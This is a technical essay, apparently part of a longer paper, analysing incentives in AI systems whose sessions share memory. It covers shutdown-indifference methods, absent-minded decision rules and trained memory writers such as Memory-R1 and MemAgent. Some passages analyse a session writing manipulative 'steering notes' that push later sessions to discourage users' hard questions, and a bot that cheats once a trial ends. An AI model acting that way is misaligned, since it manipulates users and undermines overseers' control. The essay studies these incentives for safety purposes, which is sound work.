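Everitt and colleagues include current-RF optimization, in which an agent judges the future by its current reward function, among methods that remove control incentives. In this example, if session 1 judges session 2 by the current goal, it has no incentive to write down an easier one. It still has an incentive to suppress the user's request unless it also ignores the note's effect on session 2's goal.

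Ignoring that effect makes session 1 indifferent to the user's request, so even a slight penalty for writing would lead it to leave the request out. Carey discusses related problems with two methods for making AI systems accept shutdown. One of them, *utility indifference*, gives the system a reward calculated to compensate it for being shut down. The equivalent here is to give session 1 a reward of 0.3 for recording the new goal, which makes up for the lower accuracy. But a system compensated this way may have no reason to make sure it receives the correct instruction, or to maintain equipment that it uses only during shutdown.

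*Causal indifference* has the system evaluate its choices as though something outside its control had set the instruction. A session trained this way would treat the recorded goal as given and have reason to prepare for either goal, for instance by leaving notes that help with both speed and accuracy. According to Carey, this method still gives the system no incentive to keep the human properly informed.

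### Incentives with several open decisions

Whether session 2 has a response incentive likewise depends on how one models session 1. As shown earlier, session 2 has a response incentive on the note if session 1 always writes W1 = S, or if one policy sets all the rules. If a script writes 0 for every user, all reply rules earn 1/2 and session 2 has no such incentive. When the sessions are separate players with a shared score, the reply depends on the note only in the informative equilibria.

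Carey's 2024 thesis supplies the definition of control and response incentives for several decisions that van Merwijk and colleagues had left to future work. It picks out one decision, fixes the rules at all the others, and asks whether the single-decision incentive is present. The answer can depend on which rules one fixes, so there are four versions:

| | Other rules taken from optimal policies | Other rules taken from any policies |
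|---|---|---|
| Incentive present for all of them | A-optimal | A-pre-optimal |
| Incentive present for at least one | E-optimal | E-pre-optimal |

The optimal versions describe a fully trained system, while the pre-optimal ones also cover systems that choose badly. An A-pre-optimal incentive is the strongest: it implies an A-optimal one, which implies an E-optimal one, which implies an E-pre-optimal one.

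Carey's example is a combination lock with two digits, both of which must be 9. If the first digit is 9, the second decision has a control incentive on the second digit, because only a 9 will open the lock. If the first digit is 8, no choice of second digit will open the lock, so there is no incentive. The second decision therefore has an A-optimal control incentive but not an A-pre-optimal one.

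The running example gives the same result when all decisions maximize R1 + R2. Under both optimal policies, session 2's reply depends on the note, so session 1 has an A-optimal control incentive on the store. This incentive isn't A-pre-optimal, because session 2 ignores the note under some policies. Session 2's response incentive on the note is also A-optimal but not A-pre-optimal, because session 1 might write the same note for everyone.

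Carey proves that the single-decision graphical tests can rule out all four versions of an incentive. We replace every other decision with a chance node and apply the usual test. If the graph fails the test, no version of the incentive exists. The earlier negative results therefore hold however the other session behaves. Session 2 has no response incentive on the note if its task is unrelated, and session 1 has no control incentive on the store if R1 is the only utility.

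Passing the test is less informative. It shows that the graph admits an E-pre-optimal incentive, the weakest version, but Carey doesn't claim that it settles the stronger ones, and it can't establish that the graph admits an A-optimal control incentive. Suppose session 2 again has to report a bit, T, that it can see, and the note has no bearing on T. The graph passes the test because a path still leads from the note through session 2's reply to R2. But in every model with this graph, some optimal policy has session 2 ignore the note, and under that policy session 1 can't affect R2. An A-optimal control incentive on the store is therefore impossible.

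An E-optimal control incentive is still possible. Suppose session 1 always writes 0, and session 2 answers correctly after a 0 but would answer wrongly after a 1. This policy is optimal because session 1 never writes 1. But with session 2's rule fixed, writing 1 instead of 0 would lose a full point, so session 1 has a control incentive on the store. A policy can therefore be optimal even if session 2 would obey a harmful note, as long as session 1 never writes it.

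Carey leaves open the case of several agents with different objectives, though he notes that Hammond and colleagues laid some of the groundwork in 2023 by formalizing multi-agent causal models. He expects the single-agent tests to err in both directions. They may allow incentives that are ruled out by assuming equilibrium, which limits how the other agents can behave. In the last row of the table of readings, for example, a path runs from the note to session 2's score, but session 2 doesn't respond to the note in any equilibrium. The tests may also miss incentives that agents create, by routes the graph doesn't show, when they respond strategically to one another's policies.

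Everitt and colleagues give an example of such a route from reinforcement learning. An *actor* chooses actions to get a high score from a *critic*, whose goal is to predict the actual reward. The actor behaves as though it were trying to control the future state, even though it doesn't meet the single-decision definition of a control incentive.

The same thing can happen if a learned grader scores session 1's notes. When the grade depends only on the note, the store doesn't meet the path criterion for a control incentive. But if the developer trains the grader to predict session 2's score, session 1 has as much reason to write the steering note as if that score counted directly. Modeling the grader as another player doesn't solve the problem. In a similar case, Carey observes that adding the critic's scoring function as a decision, chosen to minimize prediction error, would not change which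 variables meet the path criterion.

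## Sessions that run the same decision rule

The three readings above all allow each session its own decision rule. But the sessions of one AI system usually run the same model weights, so a single rule determines what every session does with what it sees. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) notes that users may run the same source code many times in different contexts, and suggests that it can be useful to treat all these instances as one agent that has different information in different places. Sharing a rule ties sessions together more closely than sharing a goal, because sessions with the same rule behave alike whenever they see the same input. Sessions that share a goal but have separate rules can instead divide a job between them in advance.

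### Mechanised diagrams

Unlike an ordinary influence diagram, a *mechanised diagram* shows which decisions share a rule. It gives every node an extra parent, which holds the probabilities for a chance node, the scoring function for a utility node, and the decision rule for a decision node. A parent that holds a decision rule is called a rule node, and arrows run into it from whatever could change which rule is best. The solubility test described earlier also adds a node for each rule.

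*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) treats each arrow from a rule node to a decision as an independent draw from that rule. Two decisions with arrows from the same rule node therefore follow one rule but randomize separately. This lets the paper distinguish two kinds of imperfect memory. An agent is *forgetful* if it forgets an earlier observation or choice but has a separate rule for each decision. It is *absent-minded* if it can't tell whether it has already made a decision, which the diagram shows as one rule node with arrows to several decisions.

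They illustrate the difference with a coin game. In one version, Bob submits a move in advance and must confirm it on the day, but by then he has forgotten what he submitted. He counts as forgetful because he can still have one rule for submitting and another for confirming. In the other version, Bob's coin starts heads up and he decides whether to turn it over. When he sees heads, he can't remember whether he has already decided, so he decides again by the same rule. Both versions have the same ordinary graph, with two decisions and no arrow from the first to the second, but the mechanised diagram has two rule nodes for Bob in the first version and one in the second.

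Two decisions can share a rule only if they have the same options and the same possible observations. If every prompt included the session's number, a single rule could contain a different instruction for each session, so sharing it would make no difference.

In the running example, session 1 sees the user's preference as a bit and session 2 sees the note as a bit. Suppose the prompt doesn't show which of the two a session is seeing, and one rule sets both replies. The literal code still earns 2. The reversed code, which also earned 2 before, now earns only 1, because session 1 must repeat the bit it sees while session 2 must reverse it, and one rule can't do both. If the prompt labels the note as a note, both codes earn 2 again.

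Fox and colleagues note that earlier work on influence diagrams did not model absent-mindedness, and that the usual definition of sufficient recall assumes each rule governs a single decision. The graphical results in the previous sections therefore don't automatically apply to sessions that share a rule.

### Two replies that must differ

Suppose two sessions together score 1 if their replies differ and 0 if they match. For example, the user might want two different names for a product, with each session proposing one. Each reply is 0 or 1, and the sessions have nothing to learn about the user. The example and its values are worked out here from the definitions above.

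When the two sessions' rules are chosen together but can differ, session 1 always replies 0 and session 2 always replies 1. They score 1 without a memory store, so the store is immaterial, as it was when the two replies had to match.

Suppose both sessions follow the same rule and there is no memory store. If the rule gives the reply 1 with probability q, drawn separately in each session, the replies differ with probability 2q(1 − q). This is 0 for any rule that doesn't randomize and reaches its maximum of 1/2 at q = 1/2. For example, two sessions of a language model with random sampling switched off would give the same reply and score 0.

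A one-bit store solves the problem. It starts empty, and every session reads it before replying. Under the shared rule, a session replies 0 and marks the store if the store is empty, and replies 1 if it is already marked, so the sessions' replies always differ.

| | No store | One-bit store |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rules, chosen together | 1 | 1 |
| One shared rule, randomizing allowed | 1/2 | 1 |
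| One shared rule, no randomizing | 0 | 1 |

Sharing a rule also changes the incentives, even though the ordinary graph stays the same. With separate rules, some optimal policies ignore the store, so session 2 has no response incentive on it. With a shared rule, the only way to score 1 every time is to mark the store and reply differently once it is marked. Every optimal rule therefore makes the reply depend on the store, so session 2 has a response incentive on it. Session 1 also has a control incentive on the store, because leaving it empty would lower the score from 1 to 0.

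Fox and colleagues prove that an agent that is not absent-minded can always do as well without randomizing. But if an absent-minded agent's repeated decisions both affect its utility, in some models randomizing at each decision is strictly better than any fixed policy. Tewolde and colleagues give the practical example of a recommendation system running on many phones that are out of contact for a day. A fixed rule would show every user the same content, so the developer would learn little from the day. Randomizing on each phone would produce a more useful experiment.

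### What an empty store reveals

In the example, a session that finds an empty store can conclude that it is the first. If a user clears the store before session 2, perhaps hoping for an unbiased second opinion, session 2 acts as session 1 did. Both sessions then reply 0 and the score is 0, which is worse than the 1/2 that a rule designed for sessions without memory would get.

Other inputs can also distinguish the two sessions. If the sessions always fall on consecutive days and the prompt includes the date, the shared rule can alternate between 0 and 1 from day to day, which makes the store immaterial again.

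An unreliable store makes the inference less certain. Suppose the mark disappears with probability e before session 2 starts. Always replying 0 to an empty store then scores 1 − e. If the rule instead replies 1 to an empty store with probability q, and always replies 1 to a marked one, the expected score is

(1 − e)(1 − q) + 2eq(1 − q).

Randomizing helps once e exceeds 1/3. At e = 1/2, the best q is 1/4, which gives 0.5625 instead of 0.5. A session that finds the store empty then has a one-in-three chance of being the second session, because every first session and half of all second sessions find it empty.

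### The absent-minded driver

Judging whether a different rule would be better requires specifying how many sessions would change. A developer can replace the rule in all of them. One can also ask, from within a single session, whether a different reply would be better there if the other sessions keep using the current rule.

The standard example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A highway has two exits that look the same, and a driver who reaches one can't remember whether they have already passed the other. In the version Fox and colleagues use, the driver gets 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second, and 1 for driving past both.

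Planning from the outside, the driver chooses one probability x of leaving at any exit. The expected payoff is

4x(1 − x) + (1 − x)² = 1 + 2x − 3x²,

which is highest at x = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. Without randomizing, the best plan is to drive past both exits for a payoff of 1. Tossing a coin once before setting out and sticking to the result doesn't help either, because the driver then takes the first exit or misses both.

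The puzzle arises when the driver reconsiders on the road. Suppose the driver plans always to continue. At an exit, the driver thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving appears to be worth half of 4, or 2, which is more than the 1 from following the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein found it strange that the driver would want to change plans without new information or a change in preferences.

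Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations at the two stages differ but are consistent. One way to see this is the *modified multi-selves approach*, in which the driver controls only the action at the current exit and treats behavior at the other exit as fixed.

Suppose the driver plans to leave at each exit with probability 1/3. The driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two trips out of three, so an exit the driver reaches is the first with probability 3/5 and the second with probability 2/5.

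| Action at this exit | If it is the first (3/5) | If it is the second (2/5) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 4 | 8/5 |
| Continue | 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 | 1 | 8/5 |

The two actions are equally good, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. At any other probability, the driver would have a reason to abandon it. At x = 0, for example, leaving is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. This explains the original puzzle, because always continuing was never the best plan once randomizing was allowed. *The Forgetful Passenger* restates the result that the driver's best decision when planning is also the best decision on the road.

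A real inconsistency appears if the driver mixes the two ways of reasoning. Suppose the driver keeps the beliefs of 3/5 and 2/5 but assumes that a new probability y of exiting would apply at this exit and any later one. The expected payoff appears to be 1 + 2.4y − 1.8y², which is highest at y = 2/3. Using y = 2/3 at both exits would lower the actual expected payoff from 4/3 to 1.

Tewolde and colleagues describe two combinations of beliefs and choices that avoid this. The first combines *causal decision theory*, which assumes that a change affects only the current decision, with beliefs that count how often each decision point comes up, as in the table. The second uses *evidential decision theory*, which treats a change in the current decision as evidence of the same change wherever the situation looks the same. Its beliefs count each possible course of events once, however often the situation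 recurs in it. For the driver, the second combination gives the same calculation as planning from the outside.

The first combination agrees with the outside view about small changes in x. From within, leaving is better than continuing by (2 − 6x)/(2 − x). Multiplying this by 2 − x, the average number of exits the driver passes, counting the one taken, gives 2 − 6x, which is the derivative of the planned payoff, 1 + 2x − 3x². Tewolde and colleagues prove the relationship in general. A rule passes the causal test exactly when it satisfies the usual first-order conditions for a maximum, and gradient methods look for the points that satisfy them.

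### Where the two views disagree

A rule that meets first-order conditions may still be far from the best. Suppose two sessions without a store share a rule for choosing a file format. They score 1 if both use the old format, 2 if both use a new one and 0 if the formats differ. If the rule is to always use the old format, switching only one session lowers the score to 0, so neither session has reason to change on its own. Switching both sessions to the new format raises the score to 2. A rule that picks the new format one third of the time also meets the first-order conditions, although its expected score of 2/3 is the lowest any shared rule can have.

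The relevant comparison depends on the change being considered. A developer who replaces the model changes every session, while a user who adds an instruction to one prompt changes only that session. A control incentive is defined by changing a single decision and holding the other rules fixed, so it fits the second case. In the format example, the definition would include only what one session gains or loses by acting alone.

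Assuming that all similar decisions change together solves the format problem, but it can fail when there are several kinds of decision. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, the player chooses L, C or R in a situation that may occur twice, and X or Y in a different situation. The sequence L, R, X is worth 5, the sequence R, Y is worth 1, and every other sequence is worth 0.

| Rule | Expected payoff | No gain from changing one decision | No gain from changing all decisions in one situation |
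|---|---|---|---|
| Always C, and X | 0 | yes | no |
| Always R, and Y | 1 | yes | yes |
| L or R with equal probability, and X | 5/4 | yes | yes |

Under the first rule, the player can't reach the payoff of 5 by departing from C only once. Under the second, the player can do better only by changing both parts of the rule. The best rule always passes both tests, but passing them doesn't show that a rule is the best.

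Memory creates the same trap, as it did for the uninformative pairs of rules in the running example. If the sessions with differing replies never leave a mark and answer at random regardless of what the store holds, changing only the writing rule or only the reply rule can't raise the score above 1/2. Changing both could raise it to 1.

### How hard the best rule is to find

With perfect recall, an algorithm can find a single player's best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. Tewolde and colleagues show that with imperfect recall, it is NP-hard even to decide whether some strategy reaches a given expected payoff. The problem remains NP-hard when all of the player's decisions look alike and the tree has a depth of only 3. They also show that no algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best payoff in a reasonable amount of time, unless two complexity classes that most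 researchers believe to be different are the same.

Separate rules don't remove the difficulty. The problem remains NP-hard without absent-mindedness, for trees of depth 4 with two options at each decision.

Finding a rule that passes the causal test seems to be easier. For many familiar games, including the driver's, Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding a rule that approximately passes is complete for CLS, a class of problems that local search over continuous quantities can solve in principle. A problem in CLS can't be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, which most researchers doubt. The search may still take a long time, and the rule it finds may be as poor as always playing C.

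In the separate-agents reading, Fox and colleagues show that a game with other players may have no Nash equilibrium if a forgetful or absent-minded player can randomize only at each decision. Both versions of Bob's coin game are examples. Deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is NEXPTIME-hard in general, and NEXPTIME contains problems that provably take exponential time. An equilibrium always exists if players can randomize once at the start over complete plans. But a single absent-minded player may do worse this way than by randomizing separately at each decision, as the driver's payoffs show.

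### How much recall is worth

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, introduced the value of recall, the ratio of payoffs described earlier. Perfect recall here means that the player remembers everything it has seen and done, but learns nothing else. Applying the definition to the examples so far gives these values for the best strategies:

| Problem | With recall | Without recall | Value of recall |
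|---|---|---|---|
| Differing replies, separate rules | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Differing replies, shared rule | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Session 2's score in the running example | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Driver with payoffs 0, 4 and 1 | 4 | 4/3 | 3 |
| Driver paid 1 at the second exit, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |

The first row illustrates a general result. For a single player, recall can raise the best attainable payoff only if there are chance events or absent-mindedness. Recall raises it in the running example because session 2 has lost a random fact about the user, and in the differing-replies example because the sessions share a rule.

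Absent-mindedness can be very damaging over many sessions. In one example, a player named Lenny must choose L for the first half of n rounds and R for the second half, and any mistake ends the game with nothing. If he could remember earlier rounds, he would always earn 1. Because his memory resets after each round, he can do no better than choose at random, which succeeds with probability 2^−n, or 1/16 for four rounds and 1/1,024 for ten.

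A one-bit flag that shows whether the first half is over restores Lenny's whole payoff, so he doesn't need a full history. A flag that marks only the first round is much less useful. With four rounds, it lets Lenny get the first choice right, but he must still produce an L and then two Rs with a single rule, and his best chance of doing so is 4/27, or about 0.15. What a small memory records can matter more than its size. Berker and colleagues prove that choosing the best few distinctions for a player to remember is NP-hard, even with a tool that instantly gives the best payoff for any proposed memory. Computing the value of recall is also NP-hard.

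A player who can choose the best strategy never loses by gaining recall, but one who settles on a rule that passes the tests from within might lose. In another of their examples, the only such rule without recall is worth 1, but recall adds a second that is worth almost nothing. With more memory, the player needs rules for more situations, and a bad rule for one of them can keep the player from ever reaching it.

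### When forgetting is an advantage

Recall can also hurt a player by changing how others respond, as access to the answer did in the earlier example of half-finished work. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot, Bobble, that gives a customer, Alice, a free trial before it handles her money. If Bobble cheats during the trial, Alice receives a little compensation and the game ends. If Bobble can't remember whether the trial is over, it has reason to behave honestly both times, because it might still be in the trial and get caught cheating. Alice can then trust it, and both profit. With perfect recall, Bobble would behave well in the trial and take the money afterward. Alice would foresee this and leave, so both would end up worse off.

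Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, turn this into a design proposal. They extend a game so that a player can give up chosen memories and the other players can see when it does so. Language models are their main candidates for such players, because separate instances can each hold private information and commit to forgetting an exchange. One use is selling information. A buyer wants to inspect the information before paying, but has no reason to pay after learning it. If the buyer's agent must forget what it read unless it buys, the seller can safely reveal everything.

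The commitment works only if others can rely on it. Schlegel and Sun suggest *trusted execution environments*, protected areas of hardware that can prove which code they are running, but acknowledge that researchers have demonstrated attacks that leak information from these environments. An agent could also keep a hidden copy. For a system with persistent memory, a promise to forget would have to cover the notes, the transcripts and any other files that a later session could read.

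## Which diagram describes a trained system

The examples so far specified the open choices, the scores and the behavior of the other session. For a real system, an analyst has to determine these from its training, because they can't tell from the memory files alone which score shaped those files.

### A test for decisions

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test that doesn't assume in advance which parts of a system make decisions. It defines an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

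*Discovering Agents* gives the example of a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it 70 percent of the time by going right and 30 percent by going left. If an experimenter makes the cheese appear on the right only one time in ten, these figures swap, and a mouse with enough trials to learn this will start going left. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, even if it fits perfectly, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

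Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether one includes the process that created it. If someone changed a heater so that it cooled the room, an installed thermostat would keep operating it as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They likewise count the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy no longer adapts once training ends. The decision nodes in the diagram of a trained system therefore stand for what training adjusts.

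One could test a memory write in the running example by making the store reverse every bit throughout training while session 2 keeps reading notes literally. A writer trained on R1 + R2 will learn to reverse its notes, but a writer trained on R1 alone gets the same reward whatever it writes, so it has no reason to change. It might still drift from one kind of note to another, but Kenton and colleagues rule this out by assuming that an agent always breaks ties in the same way.

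A further experiment shows whether training rewards the contents of the store directly or only their effect on later replies. The experimenter makes session 2 ignore the store and lets the writer adapt. If the writer still responds to changes in how the store works, something must be scoring the store itself, such as a grader who opens the file. An analyst who left this grader out of the diagram would have to label the store a utility node. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether a node counts as a decision, a utility or a chance event depends on which other nodes the diagram includes.

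*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticizes this dependence. In one case, the test finds an agent only if the model has separate nodes for the rules behind its variables, although the models with and without these nodes are essentially the same. The paper proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness that does not require these nodes.

Language models raise another difficulty because they can adapt to an instruction without retraining. A model told in its prompt that the store reverses every bit may immediately reverse its notes. So the analyst has to decide whether to count adaptation within a session.

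### From a training setup to a diagram

The following procedure combines the adaptation test with the definitions from earlier sections. It is not a published method.

1. List the choices that training adjusts, and note which of them share weights. Each becomes a decision node.
2. For each choice, find every outcome that enters the score training credits to it. These outcomes are the utility nodes for that choice, and two choices by the same model can have different ones.
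3. Trace how the choice affects those outcomes. For each component along the way, record whether it stays frozen, adapts to the same score or adapts to a different one.
4. Specify the change that the analysis is about, such as a new retrieval method, and check whether anything besides the decision would adapt to it.

The third step determines which of the three interpretations fits. A frozen reader is a fixed environment. A reader trained with the writer on the same score is part of a joint policy, and a reader trained on a different score is a separate player.

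The fourth step applies Everitt and colleagues' condition that the single-decision criterion is safe when no other mechanism adapts to the intervention. Kenton and colleagues express this in terms of mechanised diagrams, where analysts can trust graphical results about incentives only if no arrow leads into the extra parent of a chance or utility node.

Even the first step can be difficult. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes a progression from memory systems that don't use reinforcement learning, to systems that use it for some operations, to systems that learn all of their memory management. In some systems of the first kind, a language model manages the memory in a way that looks agentic, but its behavior comes entirely from prompts. The model's memory writes are then chance nodes, because nothing in the memory system's development adjusts them. Whoever trained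 the underlying model may have scored similar writes, but that training would need its own diagram.

Ånestrand (2024), in *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, derives diagrams from the training process. For a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options, the full diagram has a node for the policy at every time step, with arrows into it from the previous policy, the last action and its reward. Once learning has settled, a smaller diagram with one decision and one reward can replace the full one. Its arrow from the rule that generates rewards to the policy summarizes the whole course of learning. The smaller diagram describes possible end points of training, and one can treat it as a model of goal-directed behavior only under certain conditions.

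Someone who has only the finished product can't complete the second and third steps, because they require knowledge of the training.

### Three systems that learned to write memories

Several research groups have used reinforcement learning to teach language models what to record. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to manage a memory and another to answer questions from it. *Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2025) trained only the model that writes to memory. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a single model to do both.

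| | Memory-R1 | Mem-α | MemAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What writes | a Memory Manager | a trained writer | one model |
| What answers | a separate Answer Agent | a fixed search method and a language model | the same model |
| Answering part while the writer trains | frozen, but trains in other phases | always frozen | trains with the writer |
| Score credited to a write | whether a later answer is correct | accuracy of all later answers, memory length, and two grades for that write alone | whether the final answer is correct |
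| What lies between writes | turns of a dialogue spread over several sessions | chunks of a longer text or series of conversations | segments of one document |

In Memory-R1, the Memory Manager receives new information from a dialogue, along with related entries already in memory. It can add an entry, update one, delete one or do nothing. The frozen Answer Agent then answers a question using the resulting memory, and the manager earns a point if the answer exactly matches the correct one. The diagram is W → M → L → A → R, where W is the manager's operation, M the memory store, L the retrieved text, A the answer and R the reward. Only W is a decision. The diagram admits a control incentive on M, L and A.

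The single-decision criterion applies only during the phase of training in which the Answer Agent is frozen. In another phase, Yan and colleagues freeze the manager and train the Answer Agent on the same kind of exact-match score. They expect the two models to adapt to each other as the phases alternate. This alternation is single policy updating, which could get stuck at an uninformative pair of rules in the one-bit example. The risk is lower here because both models can already read and write English.

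How much one model gains from training still depends on the other. Training the Answer Agent raised its score from a language model judge by 5.05 points with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the manager, and by 15.76 points with the stronger GPT-4o-mini. It is unclear whether to call the two models one agent or two. The algorithm by Kenton and colleagues can't resolve this, because it treats decision-makers that share the same utility, such as a human and a robot, as a single agent.

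Yan and colleagues trained their system on only 152 questions. On the LoCoMo benchmark, the best Llama version scored 45.02 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 30.41 for Mem0. The judge rated it 62.74, compared with 45.68 for Mem0. In one dialogue, a speaker who already had a dog called Buddy adopted a second, called Scout. An untrained manager deleted the entries about Buddy, while the trained one updated the memory to include both dogs.

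Yan and colleagues describe a reward based on testing the Answer Agent right after the write, so a write cannot affect its reward through later writes. Their pseudocode, however, processes several dialogue turns in a row. If the score comes only after the last turn, an early write can also raise it by influencing later writes.

**Mem-α.** Here the longer reach is explicit. The writer works through a series of text chunks and changes the memory after each one. Only then does the frozen part answer questions about the whole series. The score that Wang and colleagues credit to write t is

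r1 + r2,t + βr3 + γr4,t.

The accuracy of the answers, r1, is the same for every write, and so is r3, which rewards a short memory and equals 1 minus the ratio of the final memory's length to the total length of the chunks. The other two terms are computed separately for each write. For write t, r2,t is the share of commands that run successfully, and r4,t is the share that another language model judges valid. The developer sets the weights β and γ.

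The first write affects accuracy along the path W1 → M1 → W2 → M2 and so on, through the final memory to the answers. The graph therefore admits a control incentive for the first write on all later writes. But the second write's format reward isn't credited to the first write, so the first write has no incentive to help the second write's commands run, except where a failure would change the accuracy or length of the final memory.

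The reward for a short memory gives the writer reason to influence the store even if nobody reads it. Suppose a fact takes up 1 percent of the length of the original text, and one question in twenty depends on it. Keeping the fact raises r1 by 0.05 and lowers βr3 by 0.01β, so keeping it raises the total reward if β is below 5. With any positive β, dropping a fact that no question depends on raises the total reward, even if a real user would want that fact later. Wang and colleagues also left conflict resolution (revising or removing outdated information) out of their training data for lack of realistic benchmarks, so the accuracy reward trains the writer less in correcting old notes than in storing new ones.

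The writer was trained on sequences of up to 30,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The paper reports that it still worked well on sequences of more than 400,000 tokens, and reports significant improvements over earlier memory systems.

In **MemAgent**, Yu and colleagues refer to each model call as a conversation, but all the calls help answer one question about one document. In each call before the last, the model reads a 5,000-token segment and overwrites a 1,024-token memory. In the last call, it receives only the question and the memory. Training scores the final answer, compares the score with the average for other attempts at the same question, and credits the difference equally to every call that led to the answer.

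The memory writes and the answer all follow the same rule and are optimized for the same score, so each write can raise that score by influencing every later write and the answer. Because the writer and reader are trained together, they could also develop a way of writing that other models can't easily read. Replacing the reader with a frozen one, as Farquhar and colleagues did in the loan experiment, would help reveal this.

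The larger of the two trained models answered 80.47 percent of questions correctly with documents of 7,000 tokens and 71.09 percent with 3.5 million tokens, which takes about 700 overwrites. The accuracy of QwenLong-L1, a 32-billion-parameter model trained for long documents, fell from 72.66 percent at 7,000 tokens to 11.72 percent at 896,000. This is strong evidence that a model can learn to preserve a fact through hundreds of overwrites. But the trained model's context has space for the question at every step, so the model can use the question to select what to keep, whereas an assistant writing notes for a future session usually has to predict what that session will need.

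### What fixed questions leave out

In all three systems, the text and questions are fixed before the writer starts, so no note can change them. The diagram has no arrow from the store to the later questions, so there can be no control incentive on what the user asks. Training of this kind can't reward the manipulative steering note described earlier, which raised the score by having session 2 talk the user out of hard questions. Such training can still reward notes that exploit weaknesses in how the reader answers.

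That would change, even with identical memory software, if a developer trained the system on live users who returned after each session. A note could then affect the reply in session 2, which could affect what the user asks in session 3, and training could credit the note for an easier question.

According to *CMI-Mem* (2026), two newer systems, FineMem and MemBuilder, use artificial questions about individual sessions to reward the writer without waiting for a final result. This probably shortens the chain between a write and its score, but a reader still has to answer the questions. If the score depends on the reader's answers, the path through the reader's behavior remains, as it did when Farquhar and colleagues scored loan summaries by a frozen model's decisions. Another newer system, AgeMem, combines handwritten rules about memory management with a language model judge. Where a rule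 checks only the form of a write, the resulting score doesn't depend on any later answer.

### A critic that predicts later outcomes

The simple diagram can mislead when part of the score is learned, as in the earlier example of an actor that follows a critic's scores. Kenton and colleagues trace the problem to the paths in the diagram. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, so the path from the action to that utility passes through neither the state of the world nor the actual reward. The ordinary criterion therefore finds no control incentive on either, even though the action changes the state, which determines the reward.

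Treating the critic as the only agent doesn't help, because in that diagram neither the state nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's prediction to its utility. Kenton and colleagues report that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned the reliability of incentive analysis in 2019 because that diagram seemed a reasonable way to draw the system.

The adaptation test reveals a connection that both diagrams omit. If the effects of the actions change, the actor carries on as before when the critic is frozen, but when the critic keeps learning, its predictions change and so do the actor's choices. How the environment works therefore affects the critic's rule, which in turn affects the actor's rule, and only a mechanised diagram shows this connection. Merging the actor and critic into one decision also solves the problem, because the path then runs from the action through the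 state to the reward, and the ordinary criterion identifies the control incentive.

The same is true of the learned grader of notes described earlier. Suppose its grades make a steering note worth writing even though the note lowers R1. Then the store starts losing every note. If the grader stays frozen, session 1 keeps writing notes that no later session can read, but if the grader retrains, it grades the note no higher than writing nothing, and session 1 stops writing it.

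Many reinforcement learning algorithms use a critic, so finding one does not mean the diagram is wrong. Yan and colleagues trained Memory-R1 with both PPO, which has a critic, and GRPO, which compares several attempts instead. With both, the manager's reward already comes from a later answer, so PPO's critic does not add an outcome missing from the diagram.

A critic affects which diagram applies only if it brings in outcomes beyond the score in the diagram. Its estimate of the situation before a write is the same for every note, so subtracting it favors none of them, but its estimate of the situation after the write can favor one note over another. For example, a developer might train on one session at a time and add such an estimate at the end of each session to represent the future. The recorded rewards would then contain only R1, but a note could still get credit for its expected effect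 on R2.

A similar ambiguity affects Everitt and colleagues' proposal to reward a recommender system for predicted clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly build the click predictor from past user data. If users began to react differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the system's policy. The system could then influence users' opinions in a goal-directed way, even though its diagram would look the same with a predictor that never adapts to such changes.

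### Selection among policies

A developer can also introduce a cross-session utility after training ends. Suppose a developer trains each version of an assistant only on R1, then releases the version whose users report the best results over the following month. Choosing a version is another decision, with arrows to that version's rules for writing and replying, and its utility is the month's results. The write still has no utility beyond R1, but the process that produced the released assistant does.

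Because R1 does not depend on the note, training leaves note-writing to chance or habit. Suppose one training run in ten produces a version that writes steering notes without lowering R1. The probability that at least one of 20 versions does this is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 0.88. If there is such a version, its notes raise the scores of later sessions from 0.6 to 0.9, and the versions are otherwise equal and measured accurately, the developer will release a version with this habit. The result is the same for honest and manipulative notes if they raise the scores equally.

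Selection can only act on differences between versions that remain after training. If writing the note lowers R1 by 0.1, effective training on R1 will remove the note-writing habit from most versions before the developer compares them. A developer who wants to prevent cross-session influence should therefore examine both how versions were trained and how they were chosen.

Selection can also reward a model's effects on other models. The manager in Memory-R1 gets no reward during its training for making the Answer Agent easier to train in the next phase. But a developer who repeated the whole procedure and kept the manager and Answer Agent pair with the best results would favor managers that happened to have this effect. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent's choice affects only another agent's score, but its rule for choosing can change how the other agent behaves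 and thereby affect its own score. Their method does not detect this indirect effect, and they leave open which agents learn to use it.

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues studied an early version of the problem with learners that were supposed to optimize only their immediate results. An outer process that favored the more successful learners could lead the learners to change their own later inputs.

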